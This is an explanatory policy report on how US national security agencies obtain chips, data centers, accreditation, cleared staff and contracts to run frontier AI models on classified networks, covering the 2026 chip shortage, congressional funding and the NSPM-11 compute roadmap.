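# Government computing power for AI and who can deploy advanced models in national security

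## What does it take to run a frontier model on a classified network?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Most people use one over the internet, sending their questions to a data center run by the developer or a cloud company. A classified network, which a government uses for secret information, is physically separate from the public internet, so its users cannot reach a model on the developer's servers. Someone has to install a copy of the model on machines within the network. In *Securing Intelligence*, an MIT report, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) call such isolated systems a strategic necessity because of concerns about data sovereignty, security and privacy.

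To use its copy of the model on a classified network, an agency also needs all of the following: money, suitable chips, a building with enough power and cooling, security accreditation, staff with clearances, and a contract that permits the use. Congress controls the money, chipmakers and cloud companies control most of the hardware, government security officials control accreditation and clearances, and the developer controls the model.

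### Training, inference and the demand for compute

Compute means the chips, servers, data centers and electricity used to train or run AI models. A large language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. To train one, the developer runs it over enormous amounts of text, adjusts the weights until its predictions improve, and saves the result as a file. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. Agencies mostly need inference on classified networks, since the developer has usually trained the model elsewhere. Training and inference both run on specialized chips called accelerators, also known as GPUs. The American company NVIDIA designs most of them.

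A model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a short word or part of a longer one. As a rule of thumb, each token takes about two arithmetic operations for every parameter in use, so longer answers require more computation. As an illustration, suppose an older chatbot answers a question in 300 tokens. A reasoning model might write 10,000 tokens of working before giving the same 300-token answer, or about 34 times as much text. An agent, meaning a model that carries out a task by using software tools and reading the results, may repeat that cycle dozens of times before it finishes. Actual token counts vary widely between tasks. Longer text also takes more memory, because the chips must keep a separate record of each user's conversation so far.

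NVIDIA sells the newer version of its Grace Blackwell rack as "purpose-built for test-time scaling inference", meaning the use of more computing power while a model is answering. Grace Blackwell chips come in dense, liquid-cooled racks that draw far more power than older servers. Governments did not plan for this much demand. New models use more computing power than many technology experts expected even a year or two earlier, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a May 2026 New York Times report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

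### Secret networks and impact levels

According to DW, the US government sorts classified information into three main levels: confidential, secret and top secret. Some unclassified information also needs protection. The Pentagon (the US Defense Department, also called the Department of War by the administration) keeps separate networks for different levels. NIPRNet carries unclassified information, SIPRNet carries secret information, and JWICS carries top-secret intelligence.

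The Pentagon uses a scale of "impact levels" for cloud computing. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's information technology, defines them in its *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025). Level 2 covers unclassified information that needs no special control. Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, and Level 5 covers the more sensitive controlled unclassified information and unclassified national security systems. (A national security system is a federal information system used for intelligence, cryptology, military command or weapons, or one that holds classified information.) Level 6 covers classified information up to secret.

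The guide stops at secret and leaves anything higher to other Pentagon policies, so it is hard to tell exactly what the Pentagon means by "Impact Level 7." In May 2026 the Pentagon said in the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that eight technology companies would deploy AI in its "Impact Level 6" and "Impact Level 7" environments. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes Level 7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. The Pentagon did not say when any of the models would be available there, so the announcement is evidence of agreements but offers little evidence of working systems.

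The US intelligence community consists of the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the other intelligence agencies, which the Director of National Intelligence coordinates. Much of it works at top secret or above. Its most closely held material may only go into a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), a building or room accredited for that purpose. This requirement applies to server halls as well as analysts' offices.

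### Money, chips and a building

An agency first needs funding, which usually takes more than a year to secure and start spending. The agency writes a request, the White House approves or trims it, and Congress votes on it, normally in the annual spending bills. Congress can also provide money through reconciliation, a special budget bill outside the annual ones. To move faster, an administration can shift money that Congress has already granted for something else, as the administration did in 2026 to ease a chip shortage, but only in much smaller amounts.

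The chips come from NVIDIA and a few competitors, and an agency that rents its compute depends on what its cloud provider has been able to buy. Delivery times depend on world demand. NVIDIA typically releases a new chip every year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, so a budget request that names one generation may not be funded until the next is on sale.

The chips also need a data center. In a classified cloud, a commercial provider runs data centers used only for secret or top-secret government work, and decides when to build or refit them. With government-owned compute, the government owns and controls both the chips and the data center, and makes that decision itself. Installing the machines is quick if the site is ready. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* gives a deployment time of weeks instead of the months it used to take, but this is a vendor's figure and assumes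 the hall already has power and cooling. A new hall with its own grid connection generally takes more than a year.

### A worked example: one trillion parameters

A model with one trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes (1 terabyte) of memory for its weights if each parameter is stored in 8 bits (one byte), a common format for inference. Users' text takes additional memory. The parameter count is an assumption, since developers of the leading closed models rarely publish their sizes.

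NVIDIA's previous generation of hardware came as a server with eight chips, either the H100 or the later H200, which has more memory. The server's user guide (NVIDIA, 2025) gives the specifications of both, and a second guide (NVIDIA, 2025) covers the Grace Blackwell rack, the GB200. The rack's memory figure comes from NVIDIA's product page.

| | Eight H100 chips | Eight H200 chips | Grace Blackwell rack |
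|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 8 | 8 | 72 |
| Accelerator memory | 640 GB | 1,128 GB | 13,400 GB |
| Left over after 1,000 GB of weights | Model does not fit | 128 GB | 12,400 GB |
| Power | up to 10.2 kW | up to 10.2 kW | about 120 kW |
| Cooling | Air | Air | Liquid for the processors, air for the rest |

The H100 server cannot hold the model, so an agency would have to split the weights across two servers. The H200 server holds the weights with 128 gigabytes to spare, which all the users must share for their documents and conversations. The weights fill about 7 percent of the memory in the Grace Blackwell rack.

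Twelve H200 servers would have about 13,500 gigabytes of memory and draw about 122 kilowatts, almost the same as the rack, but they would lack its wiring. Inside the rack, each chip can exchange data with any of the other 71 at about 900 gigabytes a second, while an ordinary network card between machines carries about 50. Many large models contain numerous specialist sub-networks, or "experts", and use only a few of them for each token. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, credits the rack's lead in serving such models to these direct links, because operators can spread the experts over dozens of chips without using the slower network. NVIDIA advertises inference 30 times faster than on H100 servers for a trillion-parameter-class model. This is the seller's projection for one chosen set of conditions, and I expect, as most buyers do, a smaller gain in ordinary use.

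In a design guide for air-cooled data centers, NVIDIA (2023) offers layouts with one, two or four H100 servers in a cabinet, drawing 10.2, 20.4 or 40.8 kilowatts. The Grace Blackwell rack draws about three times as much as the fullest of those cabinets. NVIDIA also asks for at least 157 cubic feet of air a minute for each kilowatt, so one H100 server needs about 1,600. Cooling the Grace Blackwell rack with air alone would take nearly 19,000 cubic feet a minute. NVIDIA instead cools the rack's processors with liquid running through cold plates, so the room needs piping that brings coolant to the rack. An older, air-cooled room may already have chilled water for its air conditioning, but it usually has no liquid lines running to the racks.

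Most data centers fall well short of even the older servers' needs. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, found that 4 to 5 kilowatts is still the most common rack density, and that 76 percent of facilities have no rack at 30 kilowatts or above. A hall with 40 cabinets at 5 kilowatts each has 200 kilowatts in total, more than enough for one new 120-kilowatt rack, but its wiring delivers only 5 kilowatts to each position, and its air conditioning is designed for heat spread evenly across the floor. The survey is a rough guide at best to classified halls, whose owners do not publish such figures. However, in Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026), 52 percent of respondents had built or upgraded space for high-density equipment in the past year.

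There are ways around the problem, but they have drawbacks. The server maker Supermicro (2025) sells units that transfer heat from the liquid to the air for sites without a cooling tower and water supply, but the building must still remove that heat. Lockwood describes a version that spreads the system over two racks, for data centers that cannot support 120 kilowatts in one. Four of the newer eight-chip Blackwell servers fit in a standard rack and together draw about 56 kilowatts, according to NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*. An operator can also store the weights at 4 bits, which halves the memory needed to 500 gigabytes and lets the assumed model fit on the H100 server, but sometimes reduces quality.

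### Accreditation and the authority to operate

Even if the machines work and the facility is suitable, a system may not handle government data until a responsible person, the authorizing official, accepts the risk. This formal decision, called an authority to operate, allows that particular system to run on a government network.

Using a cloud service at the secret level requires two approvals. DISA first examines the provider. If the service meets the government's strictest general cloud baseline and the Pentagon's extra controls, it receives a provisional authorization for a given impact level, which makes it eligible to host Pentagon work. The "mission owner", usually a program manager, must then get an authority to operate for the system that will run on the service. As DISA describes the process, the mission owner chooses an impact level to suit the data, picks a service with the matching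 authorization, and settles in writing which security duties fall to the provider. The owner also registers the system's network traffic and arranges for a team to defend the system. The authorizing official then weighs the remaining risk.

*Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains why one user's approval does not carry over to the next. The approving official judges people, processes and technology together, for one mission, so the same software needs a new authority to operate when it has different users and a different purpose. An AI model that one command uses lawfully on a secret network may therefore have to go through approval again before another command can use it.

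It is hard to say how long this takes. Carroll searched public and internal government repositories and found no benchmarks for the process or any stage of it, and the available estimates use different start and end points. Anecdotes suggest it takes months. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, says in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that even installing Microsoft Office "takes months and months and months."

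Carroll considers the process slow, duplicative and often more about paperwork than security, and wants approvals to transfer automatically between services for many kinds of system. But the study does not go as far as the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory body, which proposed skipping compliance before authorization altogether. Fining a contractor afterwards would not recover sensitive data leaked by a system that nobody had assessed.

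Assessors have another reason to be careful with language models, because a model that searches a large store of documents can combine facts from several restricted sources into one summary and show it to someone who isn't cleared for all of them. Federal News Network's commentary *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* (2026) recommends tagging every document, and every fragment the model can retrieve, with its classification and access rules. An agency may therefore have to tag its own data before it can safely turn the model on.

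### Cleared staff, the weights and the contract

The people who run the machines need security clearances, which the company cannot grant. The government investigates each person and decides whether to clear them, which commonly takes many months for top secret. A developer whose best engineers lack clearances cannot simply send them in when something goes wrong with the model. Even at the unclassified Levels 4 and 5, DISA limits administrators to US citizens, nationals and other "U.S. persons".

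The developer decides whether to hand over the weights, but it doesn't need to own the machines they run on. Anthropic's Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through a 2024 deal in which Palantir supplied the secure software platform and Amazon Web Services supplied the cloud, Fortune (2026) reports. Once such a platform exists, loading a model is the fastest step. Scientific American reports that swapping models takes minutes, though the new model must pass its security reviews first. A copy inside the network does not update itself, so each new version needs another delivery, and the weights need protection from theft once they arrive.

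Finally, the developer and the agency must agree, sometimes through a cloud company, on what the model may do. These negotiations have no set length. An "any lawful use" clause lets the government use the model for anything the law permits, with no further limits from the developer. The government can also restrict a developer's government business by designating it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier is a security risk. A contract with a department may not cover every agency within it. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that in May 2026 OpenAI had an agreement with the Pentagon that did not include the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon.

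One public case suggests how long deployment takes when the expensive parts, the chips and the building, are already in place. In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a partnership with OpenAI to put the company's models on Venado, a supercomputer that the laboratory planned to move to a classified network. Venado was running OpenAI's o3 reasoning model by August 28, about seven months later (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

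### Why a commercial data center cannot switch to secret work

Commercial data centers hold far more of the newest chips than classified ones do, but the government cannot easily take over a few halls because commercial clouds save money by sharing. Many customers use the same servers, networks and staff, and engineers manage the systems remotely over the internet. At the secret level, DISA accepts only clouds that serve the Pentagon or the federal government, and they must stand alone or connect to secret networks. *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6*, by the security assessment firm Coalfire, concludes that every site therefore needs dedicated infrastructure and that its operator no longer counts as a "commercial" cloud provider for that work.

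Converting a shared data hall to classified use means moving the other customers out, cutting the outside connections and replacing the remote management tools with ones that work in isolation. Staff with security clearances must take over its operation. If the hall will handle top-secret intelligence, it must also become a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), and its walls, doors and alarms may have to be rebuilt before an inspector will approve it. Each agency then still needs its own authority to operate.

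In July 2026, CoreWeave, which rents GPUs to the big AI developers, turned to Leidos, a long-standing government contractor, for help running its platform on classified networks. Leidos will handle accreditation, secure architecture and cyber operations, while CoreWeave places its platform inside SCIFs. Constantin (2026) concludes in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that the constraint is clearance, not chips. That fits CoreWeave, which already has the chips and the experience of running them. Agencies face the opposite problem when their existing hosts have accredited halls but few of the newest chips.

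An agency that cannot wait may ask some of its questions on an unclassified network, where the newest models already run. Former intelligence officials told the New York Times that this risks exposing classified information, because even a carefully worded question can reveal what an agency is looking for.

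## What did the 2026 chip shortage stop US intelligence agencies from doing?

In the spring of 2026, a shortage of new chips on classified networks kept the CIA, the NSA and other US intelligence agencies from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT there, The New York Times reported on May 22, citing current and former officials. The officials said the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion for chips, partly to pay for the infrastructure that Grace Blackwell chips need. While waiting for Congress to approve the money, the administration was moving $800 million from other purposes to get some computing capacity sooner.

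The shortage stopped the agencies from trying OpenAI's latest models on top-secret material, though they still had AI on their classified networks, including older models. According to the Times, one of the most valuable uses of the technology is finding intercepted communications that analysts have overlooked. An agency can do that only where it keeps the intercepts.

If a Grace Blackwell rack costs $4 million, and its share of the building, power supply and networking costs another $4 million, then $9 billion would pay for about 1,100 racks with 81,000 chips, drawing about 135 megawatts. The $800 million would pay for 100 racks. Both prices are assumptions, and classified buildings probably cost more than ordinary ones.

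### Why the agencies were short

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had not set aside enough money in past years to build facilities for the newest chips, partly because of the budget calendar. Fiscal year 2026 began in October 2025, but agencies started planning for it in 2024, when Grace Blackwell was not yet in wide use and reasoning models had barely appeared. Planners would have had to predict that the new racks would need so much power and liquid cooling, and that the computation behind each answer would suddenly grow.

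The agencies also run most of their classified AI on Amazon Web Services, so they had to wait until Amazon had a suitable data hall. Computing power was very scarce across the market. Anthropic itself was so short of it that its chatbot had outages, and the company at times rationed use at peak hours.

### Which models could run on which chips

The officials said OpenAI's newest ChatGPT versions required Grace Blackwell chips, while Anthropic's Mythos ran more efficiently on the new chips but could also run on the previous generation. Anthropic had limited Mythos's April 2026 release to a small number of agencies, banks and other firms because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

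| In May 2026 | Newest ChatGPT versions | Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on Grace Blackwell | Yes | Yes |
| Runs on the previous generation | No | Yes, less efficiently |
| Contract covering the NSA | None | Close to final |

The Times doesn't explain what "require" means here. An agency can split a large model across older servers, but the model may then be too slow or expensive to be worth running. Developers also write and test their software for particular hardware. OpenAI's earlier models did work on older chips. In August 2025, the Los Alamos supercomputer Venado was running o3 on NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chips, from the generation before Blackwell. So the requirement may exist partly because OpenAI chose not to support older machines for its latest models, though the officials did not say so.

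The shortage probably affected Mythos users too. If a model runs less efficiently, the same chips produce fewer answers, so the agency has to limit how many analysts use it or how long their tasks can be.

The chips an agency can use therefore limit its choice of supplier before it compares models or negotiates a price. An agency with only older chips could run Mythos but not the newest ChatGPT, even if it preferred OpenAI's terms. It also could not test the two against each other on its own secret data. This was awkward for the administration because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, yet the White House chief of staff let the NSA keep using Mythos to get around the shortage.

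The NSA lacked both the newer chips and a contract with OpenAI, whose agreement with the Pentagon did not cover the agency. Fixing either problem alone would not have given it a free choice of models. It is also unclear whether the newest models from Google or xAI would have run on the older chips.

### The unclassified workaround

The Philadelphia Inquirer describes working on certain problems on unclassified networks as a potential workaround, without saying how much the agencies relied on it.

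A model outside the classified network suits work that starts from public material, such as translating foreign news, summarizing scientific papers or looking for flaws in open-source software. An analyst can bring the answer into the classified network through an approved transfer. The analyst cannot send secret material out to the model, so it works without the intercepts or agents' reports that might change its answer.

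The leaks that former intelligence officials warned of could happen if someone pasted in secret text by mistake, or if a series of harmless-looking questions gave a secret away. For example, an analyst might ask about the maintenance of one type of pump, then the layout of a particular port, and then the tides there on a certain night. Each question concerns public facts, but a foreign spy who obtained all three could guess that the United States was interested in a ship at that port that night. Adding detail makes an analyst's question more useful, but it also reveals more.

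Testing on an unclassified network also has limits. An agency can write fake intercepts and test the latest ChatGPT on them, but a good score may not carry over to real intercepts, which are messier and full of names and code words that appear in no public text.

### How strong is the evidence?

The details of the episode come from unnamed officials. According to Ynetnews' *Not tanks or jets*, officials also told The Information, a technology news site, about the $9 billion. That gives the account some support, but the two outlets may have spoken to the same people. Officials who want Congress to fund a secret request also have a reason to tell a newspaper how badly they need the money.

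White House spokesman Steven Cheung declined to discuss the shortage and complained of "selectively sourced, unverified claims". In the remarks the Times printed, he did not deny that the request existed or dispute either figure. The CIA, the NSA, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, and NVIDIA did not reply. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief data scientist at the NSA, argued on the record that the intelligence community needs to buy the best chips and models, but he did not confirm the reported details.

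*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a policy brief from the America First Policy Institute, supports the general picture. The institute is a think tank close to the Trump administration. The brief says that infrastructure for classified AI computing "barely exists today". It cites a 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, as evidence that the problem is worst for the Pentagon and the intelligence community.

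The main example is US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. In 2025 it was short of classified AI compute and worked with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to acquire 28 H100 chips. Central Command's chief data officer called this "a really huge, significant amount of compute capability" and knew of nobody else in the department with as much on classified networks. The 28 chips have 2,240 gigabytes of memory in total, about a sixth as much as one Grace Blackwell rack. They could hold two copies of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier worked example, with little room left for users' text. Also in 2025, commercial companies were building data centers with tens or hundreds of thousands of H100s.

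The example concerns a military command's own purchase, whereas the CIA and the NSA rent from a classified cloud that may have held far more chips. The America First Policy Institute is also promoting a proposal for Congress to direct the Energy Department and the Pentagon to build or convert classified data centers with the capacity of at least 100,000 H100s.

Classified networks were very likely badly short of modern chips in early 2026, since people with different interests describe the same problem. The two dollar figures and the claims about which model needed which chip are less certain, because they depend on what officials told reporters.

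### Why money approved now brings capacity later

Even if Congress had approved the $9 billion immediately, the agencies would have waited a long time for Amazon and other providers to build classified data centers with Grace Blackwell chips. Contracting, construction and accreditation mostly have to happen in sequence. Providers can order chips during construction, but they have to compete with commercial buyers for them.

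The America First Policy Institute suggests that secure data centers might be built or converted in 18 months, a schedule it calls ambitious. If the money had arrived on October 1, 2026, at the start of the fiscal year, the data centers would have opened around April 2028. By then NVIDIA could be selling two newer generations of chips, and some developers may have moved their best models to them. The $800 million could help sooner if a classified data center already had spare power and cooling.

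Experts told the Times that the agencies would probably need even larger sums in future. OpenAI, which would gain if more customers had the right chips, cited the article in a letter to Congress and argued that the problem required more than a one-time funding request.

### What has Congress done with the request?

Congress approves intelligence spending in two stages. An authorization act sets out what the agencies may do and how much they may spend, and an appropriations act then provides the money. Most of the amounts are secret at both stages, so it is hard to trace a single request.

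The Senate Intelligence Committee approved the intelligence authorization bill for fiscal year 2027 by 14 votes to 3 on May 20, two days before the article appeared. The committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists the administration's total request for the National Intelligence Program, the main intelligence budget, as $81.9 billion. The chip request equals about 11 percent of that total, though it is unclear whether the total includes it. The committee put the individual amounts in a classified annex. The bill has eleven sections on AI, on subjects such as labeling AI output used in targeting and sharing threat information with developers, but none covers the supply of chips to the agencies.

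In July the House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its own version. It announced that the bill would "significantly" increase funding for access to frontier models in intelligence and cyber work, but gave no amount. This shows that the committee wanted to spend more on the problem, but not that the agencies received anything.

On June 24, the White House also requested an extra $67.1 billion for the Pentagon for fiscal year 2026, including $12.1 billion for "Other Classified Programs", according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Supplemental Budget Request* (2026). That line is big enough to contain the $9 billion. *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, assumes that about $1 billion of the line is for intelligence work related to the war with Iran, and that the rest is for classified purchases and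 other intelligence activities. Those could include chips for spy agencies, but also many other things, and neither analysis links the money to chips.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued for the extra money before senators on July 21. His written testimony, the Department of War's *FY26 Supplemental Written Statement* (2026), lists "advanced computing" in an $11.6 billion package with drones, satellite networks and cyber defenses. Comparing the amounts with the June request suggests that this package leaves out the classified programs and that its computing money comes from a $5.1 billion line for "Cybersecurity and Autonomy". If so, the package cannot include the full $9 billion.

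Even generous funding for chips would not cover other AI costs, such as software. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, points out that the June request has no dedicated funding for AI software, which most commands pay for from the same accounts that fund training and maintenance. Lackey's company, Onebrief, sells such software to the military.

Later in July, House Republicans adopted a budget plan for a $95 billion reconciliation bill to pay for the Iran war and other priorities, but CBS News' *House GOP advances $95 billion plan to fund Iran war* (2026) predicted that it would struggle in the Senate. By November, Senate Republicans had still not worked out a party-line bill with billions for the Pentagon, according to a Semafor report in Political Wire's *Republicans Reckon with Iran War Funding Quagmire* (2026). On November 20, *Iran war funding fight raises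 threat of December government shutdown* (Reed, 2026) described how the dispute was complicating talks to keep the government open. If Congress passes only a stopgap funding bill, agencies generally keep spending at the previous year's level and cannot start new programs.

It is therefore unclear whether Congress has approved any of the $9 billion, and a classified annex could contain the money without the public knowing. It is also unclear how far the shortage had eased by December 2026. Little more than six months had passed since the article, too little time to build a classified data center from scratch, so any relief probably came from data halls that were already finished or under construction. *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026) reported that in June Amazon offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits, but credits make it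 cheaper to rent chips without adding any to a classified hall.

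## Which US agencies are responsible for providing the compute?

No single US agency is in charge of supplying compute for classified AI. The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department each request their own funding, buy or rent their own machines and approve their own systems. The White House budget office decides how much of each request reaches Congress, and an interagency committee writes security rules for all of them. In June 2026 President Trump ordered his science adviser and the budget office to write one plan for all the agencies, but no plan appears to have been published by early December.

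| | Pentagon | Intelligence agencies | Energy Department | Across the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets policy | Chief information officer for IT and cloud; Super Intelligence Office (formerly the Chief Digital and AI Office) for AI | The intelligence community's chief information officer | The department's chief information officers | Committee on National Security Systems |
| Asks for money | Military services and defense agencies, through the defense secretary | Each agency, through the Director of National Intelligence | The department's leaders | White House budget office approves or trims each request |
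| Buys | DISA for shared cloud services; services and commands for their own needs | CIA for a shared commercial cloud; NSA and others for their own needs | The department and its laboratories | Nobody |
| Accredits | DISA for cloud services; an authorizing official for each system | An authorizing official in each agency | The department's authorizing officials | NSA approves encryption and links between networks |
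| Operates | DISA, the military services and cloud companies | Cloud companies, the NSA and other agencies | Contractors who run the national laboratories | Nobody |

The table simplifies a few relationships. DISA answers to the Pentagon's chief information officer, so one part of the Pentagon both writes cloud policy and buys much of the cloud service. The defense secretary supervises the NSA, but most of its funding comes through the intelligence budget, and its director also has security duties for other agencies' systems.

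A military command that wants to run a frontier model on one Grace Blackwell rack at the secret level asks its military service for the money. The request competes with the service's other programs for a place in the Pentagon's budget, which the budget office and Congress then review. If the command rents the rack, it will probably order through a DISA contract, from a company whose cloud DISA has already examined. The command's authorizing official must then approve the system, and the encryption must meet NSA standards. An intelligence agency that wants the same rack for top-secret work requests the money through the Director of National Intelligence and may rent from the CIA's shared cloud. Either project needs approval from several officials, any of whom can stop it.

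### The roadmap in NSPM-11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, 2026, is about AI in the national security agencies. Section 4(b) gave the president's science adviser and the director of the Office of Management and Budget 90 days to develop a joint roadmap for ensuring that every part of the "national security enterprise" has adequate access to advanced computing. The term covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that uses national security systems or has a national security role, so it includes the State Department and the FBI.

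Neither of the two lead officials runs a data center. The science adviser can say what kind of computing the agencies need, and the budget director can put money for it into the president's request to Congress. Having the budget office as co-author makes a funding request more likely. The timing also suits the budget calendar, because agencies normally send their requests to the budget office in early fall. That round covers fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027.

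The two officials had to work "in coordination with" the defense secretary, the energy secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA. They had to consult other agencies only "as appropriate". In government drafting, coordination usually means seeking agreement, while consultation means asking for views. The CIA is not among the four named partners, although it provides the shared commercial cloud that other intelligence agencies rely on. It could still have taken part through the Director of National Intelligence or as one of the agencies consulted.

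The roadmap "should include" the commissioning of advanced AI computing facilities that meet high security requirements and can run the next generation of AI at scale. It should also include a test range for national security uses of AI. Trump set no number of chips, megawatts or sites, and did not define "adequate", so readers could disagree about whether an agency with older chips that run last year's models has adequate access.

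All of this is subject to appropriations by Congress. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the memorandum as "driving the buildout of next-generation, high-security computing facilities", which goes further than the memorandum does. Section 4(b) requires officials to write a plan, but it doesn't fund a facility or require a particular agency to build one.

In NSPM-11, Trump also gave the Director of National Intelligence, the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the NSA 120 days to start joint exchanges for AI data and models, accessible from several separate networks. If one agency has already adapted a model and brought it onto a classified network, another might be able to reuse that work. The second agency would still need chips to run the model, and the developer's contract would have to allow the transfer.

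### Has the White House issued the roadmap?

The 90 days ended on September 3, 2026. In early October, the administration's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, included the NSPM-11 fact sheet in its list of executive orders and fact sheets, but no compute roadmap. No public version of the roadmap seems to have appeared since.

This is weak evidence that the officials missed the deadline, because Trump did not tell them in Section 4(b) of NSPM-11 to publish the roadmap. He did expect publication in other parts of the memorandum, such as the requirement that agencies send their joint AI security strategy to the White House for review "prior to publication". A useful roadmap would also list which agencies lack computing power and where the government plans to put more, and officials would have good reason to classify both. They may have finished a secret roadmap on time,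 or they may still be writing it.

Classifying the plan weakens oversight because outsiders cannot check whether the agencies meet it, although the intelligence and armed services committees can still read it. Cloud companies without access also cannot use it to decide how many secure halls to build.

On June 12, a week after NSPM-11, Trump ordered a related report on cloud services for civilian agencies at the secret level and several kinds of top secret. Officials had to draft it in coordination with the roadmap, and it was due on September 10. The participants are the State, Commerce and Homeland Security departments and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency. Civilian agencies have a different problem from the NSA's, since a department with a few hundred cleared analysts could not keep a rack of 72 chips busy and would do better to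 share one.

### What the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy says about compute

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy on January 9, five months before NSPM-11. In it, the Department of War (2026) committed to "invest substantial resources" in access to AI compute, "from datacenters to the edge". The edge means places close to the fighting, such as ships, vehicles and forward bases.

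The strategy's single paragraph on compute lists three ways for the Pentagon to get it. The Pentagon will partner with companies that are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. It will work with other agencies on technical standards for new secure data centers. It will use the computing platform that the Energy Department is developing under the Genesis Mission, the administration's program for AI in science.

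Hegseth gave no amount, no deadline and no responsible official for any of this, although he was specific about almost everything else:

| Subject | Who is responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Data catalogs | Military departments and other components | 30 days |
| New models | Chief Digital and AI Office | Within 30 days of each public release |
| Hiring plans | Each component | 60 days |
| "Any lawful use" contract language | Under secretary for acquisition | 180 days |
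| Compute | Nobody named | None |

Meeting the Pentagon's target for new models depends heavily on compute, the entry that is missing. Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries so that the Pentagon can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. He also wanted leading models available to three million military and civilian staff "at all classification levels". If a new model needs Grace Blackwell chips and a classified network has only older ones, the Pentagon can't meet the target on that network, however quickly the model is delivered. Los Alamos needed about seven months for its first OpenAI model. Later models should go faster, but 30 days is still very demanding for secret and top-secret networks.

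Hegseth also set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements that do not come from law. He told the Chief Digital and AI Office to work with the chief information officer so that other parts of the department accept one office's authority to operate. These steps could save months of paperwork, but they do little for a command whose cloud provider has no chips available.

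In a speech three days later, Hegseth was somewhat clearer about responsibility. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he made computing power a task for the new team at the Chief Digital and AI Office, and said that the Pentagon would pursue its own compute on military installations. The written strategy likewise gives the office the job of unlocking "foundational enablers", which include infrastructure. Neither text specifies who pays for a data center or runs it afterwards.

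### Who handles infrastructure inside the Pentagon?

Two Pentagon offices have shared the work of providing compute for AI from the start. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks created the Chief Digital and AI Office in December 2021 and set out its duties in 2022. According to GovCIO Media's *DOD Reveals More Details for New Chief Digital and AI Officer*, the chief information officer would keep the lead on core infrastructure, and the new office would help set the requirements.

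The AI office originally reported to the deputy secretary, but in 2025 the Pentagon put the under secretary for research and engineering in charge of it. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that some analysts warned this would bury AI within the department. Andrew Mapes, then the office's acting deputy, argued that the change let the office move faster. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) explains that Hegseth made the under secretary the department's only chief technology officer in January 2026, with the AI office and several innovation agencies in the same structure.

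This arrangement may help with experiments, since one official now oversees both the people who build AI tools and those who look for new commercial technology. Some infrastructure is still outside the arrangement, because the chief information officer and DISA are elsewhere in the department. DISA houses the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a set of cloud contracts that the Department of War CIO describes as a $9 billion program. This is separate from the intelligence agencies' $9 billion chip request. DISA also has a $931 million agreement for data-center capacity, which its hosting director says complements the cloud contracts.

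Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wants a larger role for her office. In Nextgov/FCW's *Seizing the digital advantage at DOD* (2026), she describes turning it from a "backend policy shop" into a more strategic unit. One of her new advisers used to lead the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, and another advises on data infrastructure and AI. Their experience could make her office a better supplier of AI computing, but the Pentagon now has two ambitious offices with overlapping interests in the same computers.

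On November 13, 2026, the Pentagon renamed the Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office. In September, Trump had ordered agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the new name does not refer to a new kind of system. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that existing programs and partnerships continue. It describes the office's job as getting AI tools to the armed forces quickly and widely, and that description does not mention data centers.

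The change has made it harder to find out who does what. Vincent (2026) found in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's website now lists only its head, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy, Mapes. An anonymous source told her that several other senior posts were empty, and Pentagon spokespeople would not describe the office's current structure. Somebody there may be responsible for compute, but a company or a member of Congress could not find out who from the website.

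### NSPM-12 and the NSA's role

The NSA influences other agencies' computing mainly through security rules. Trump set these out on June 12 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which covers the cybersecurity of national security systems, including any classified AI cluster. The memorandum replaced two directives, one from 1990 and one from 2022.

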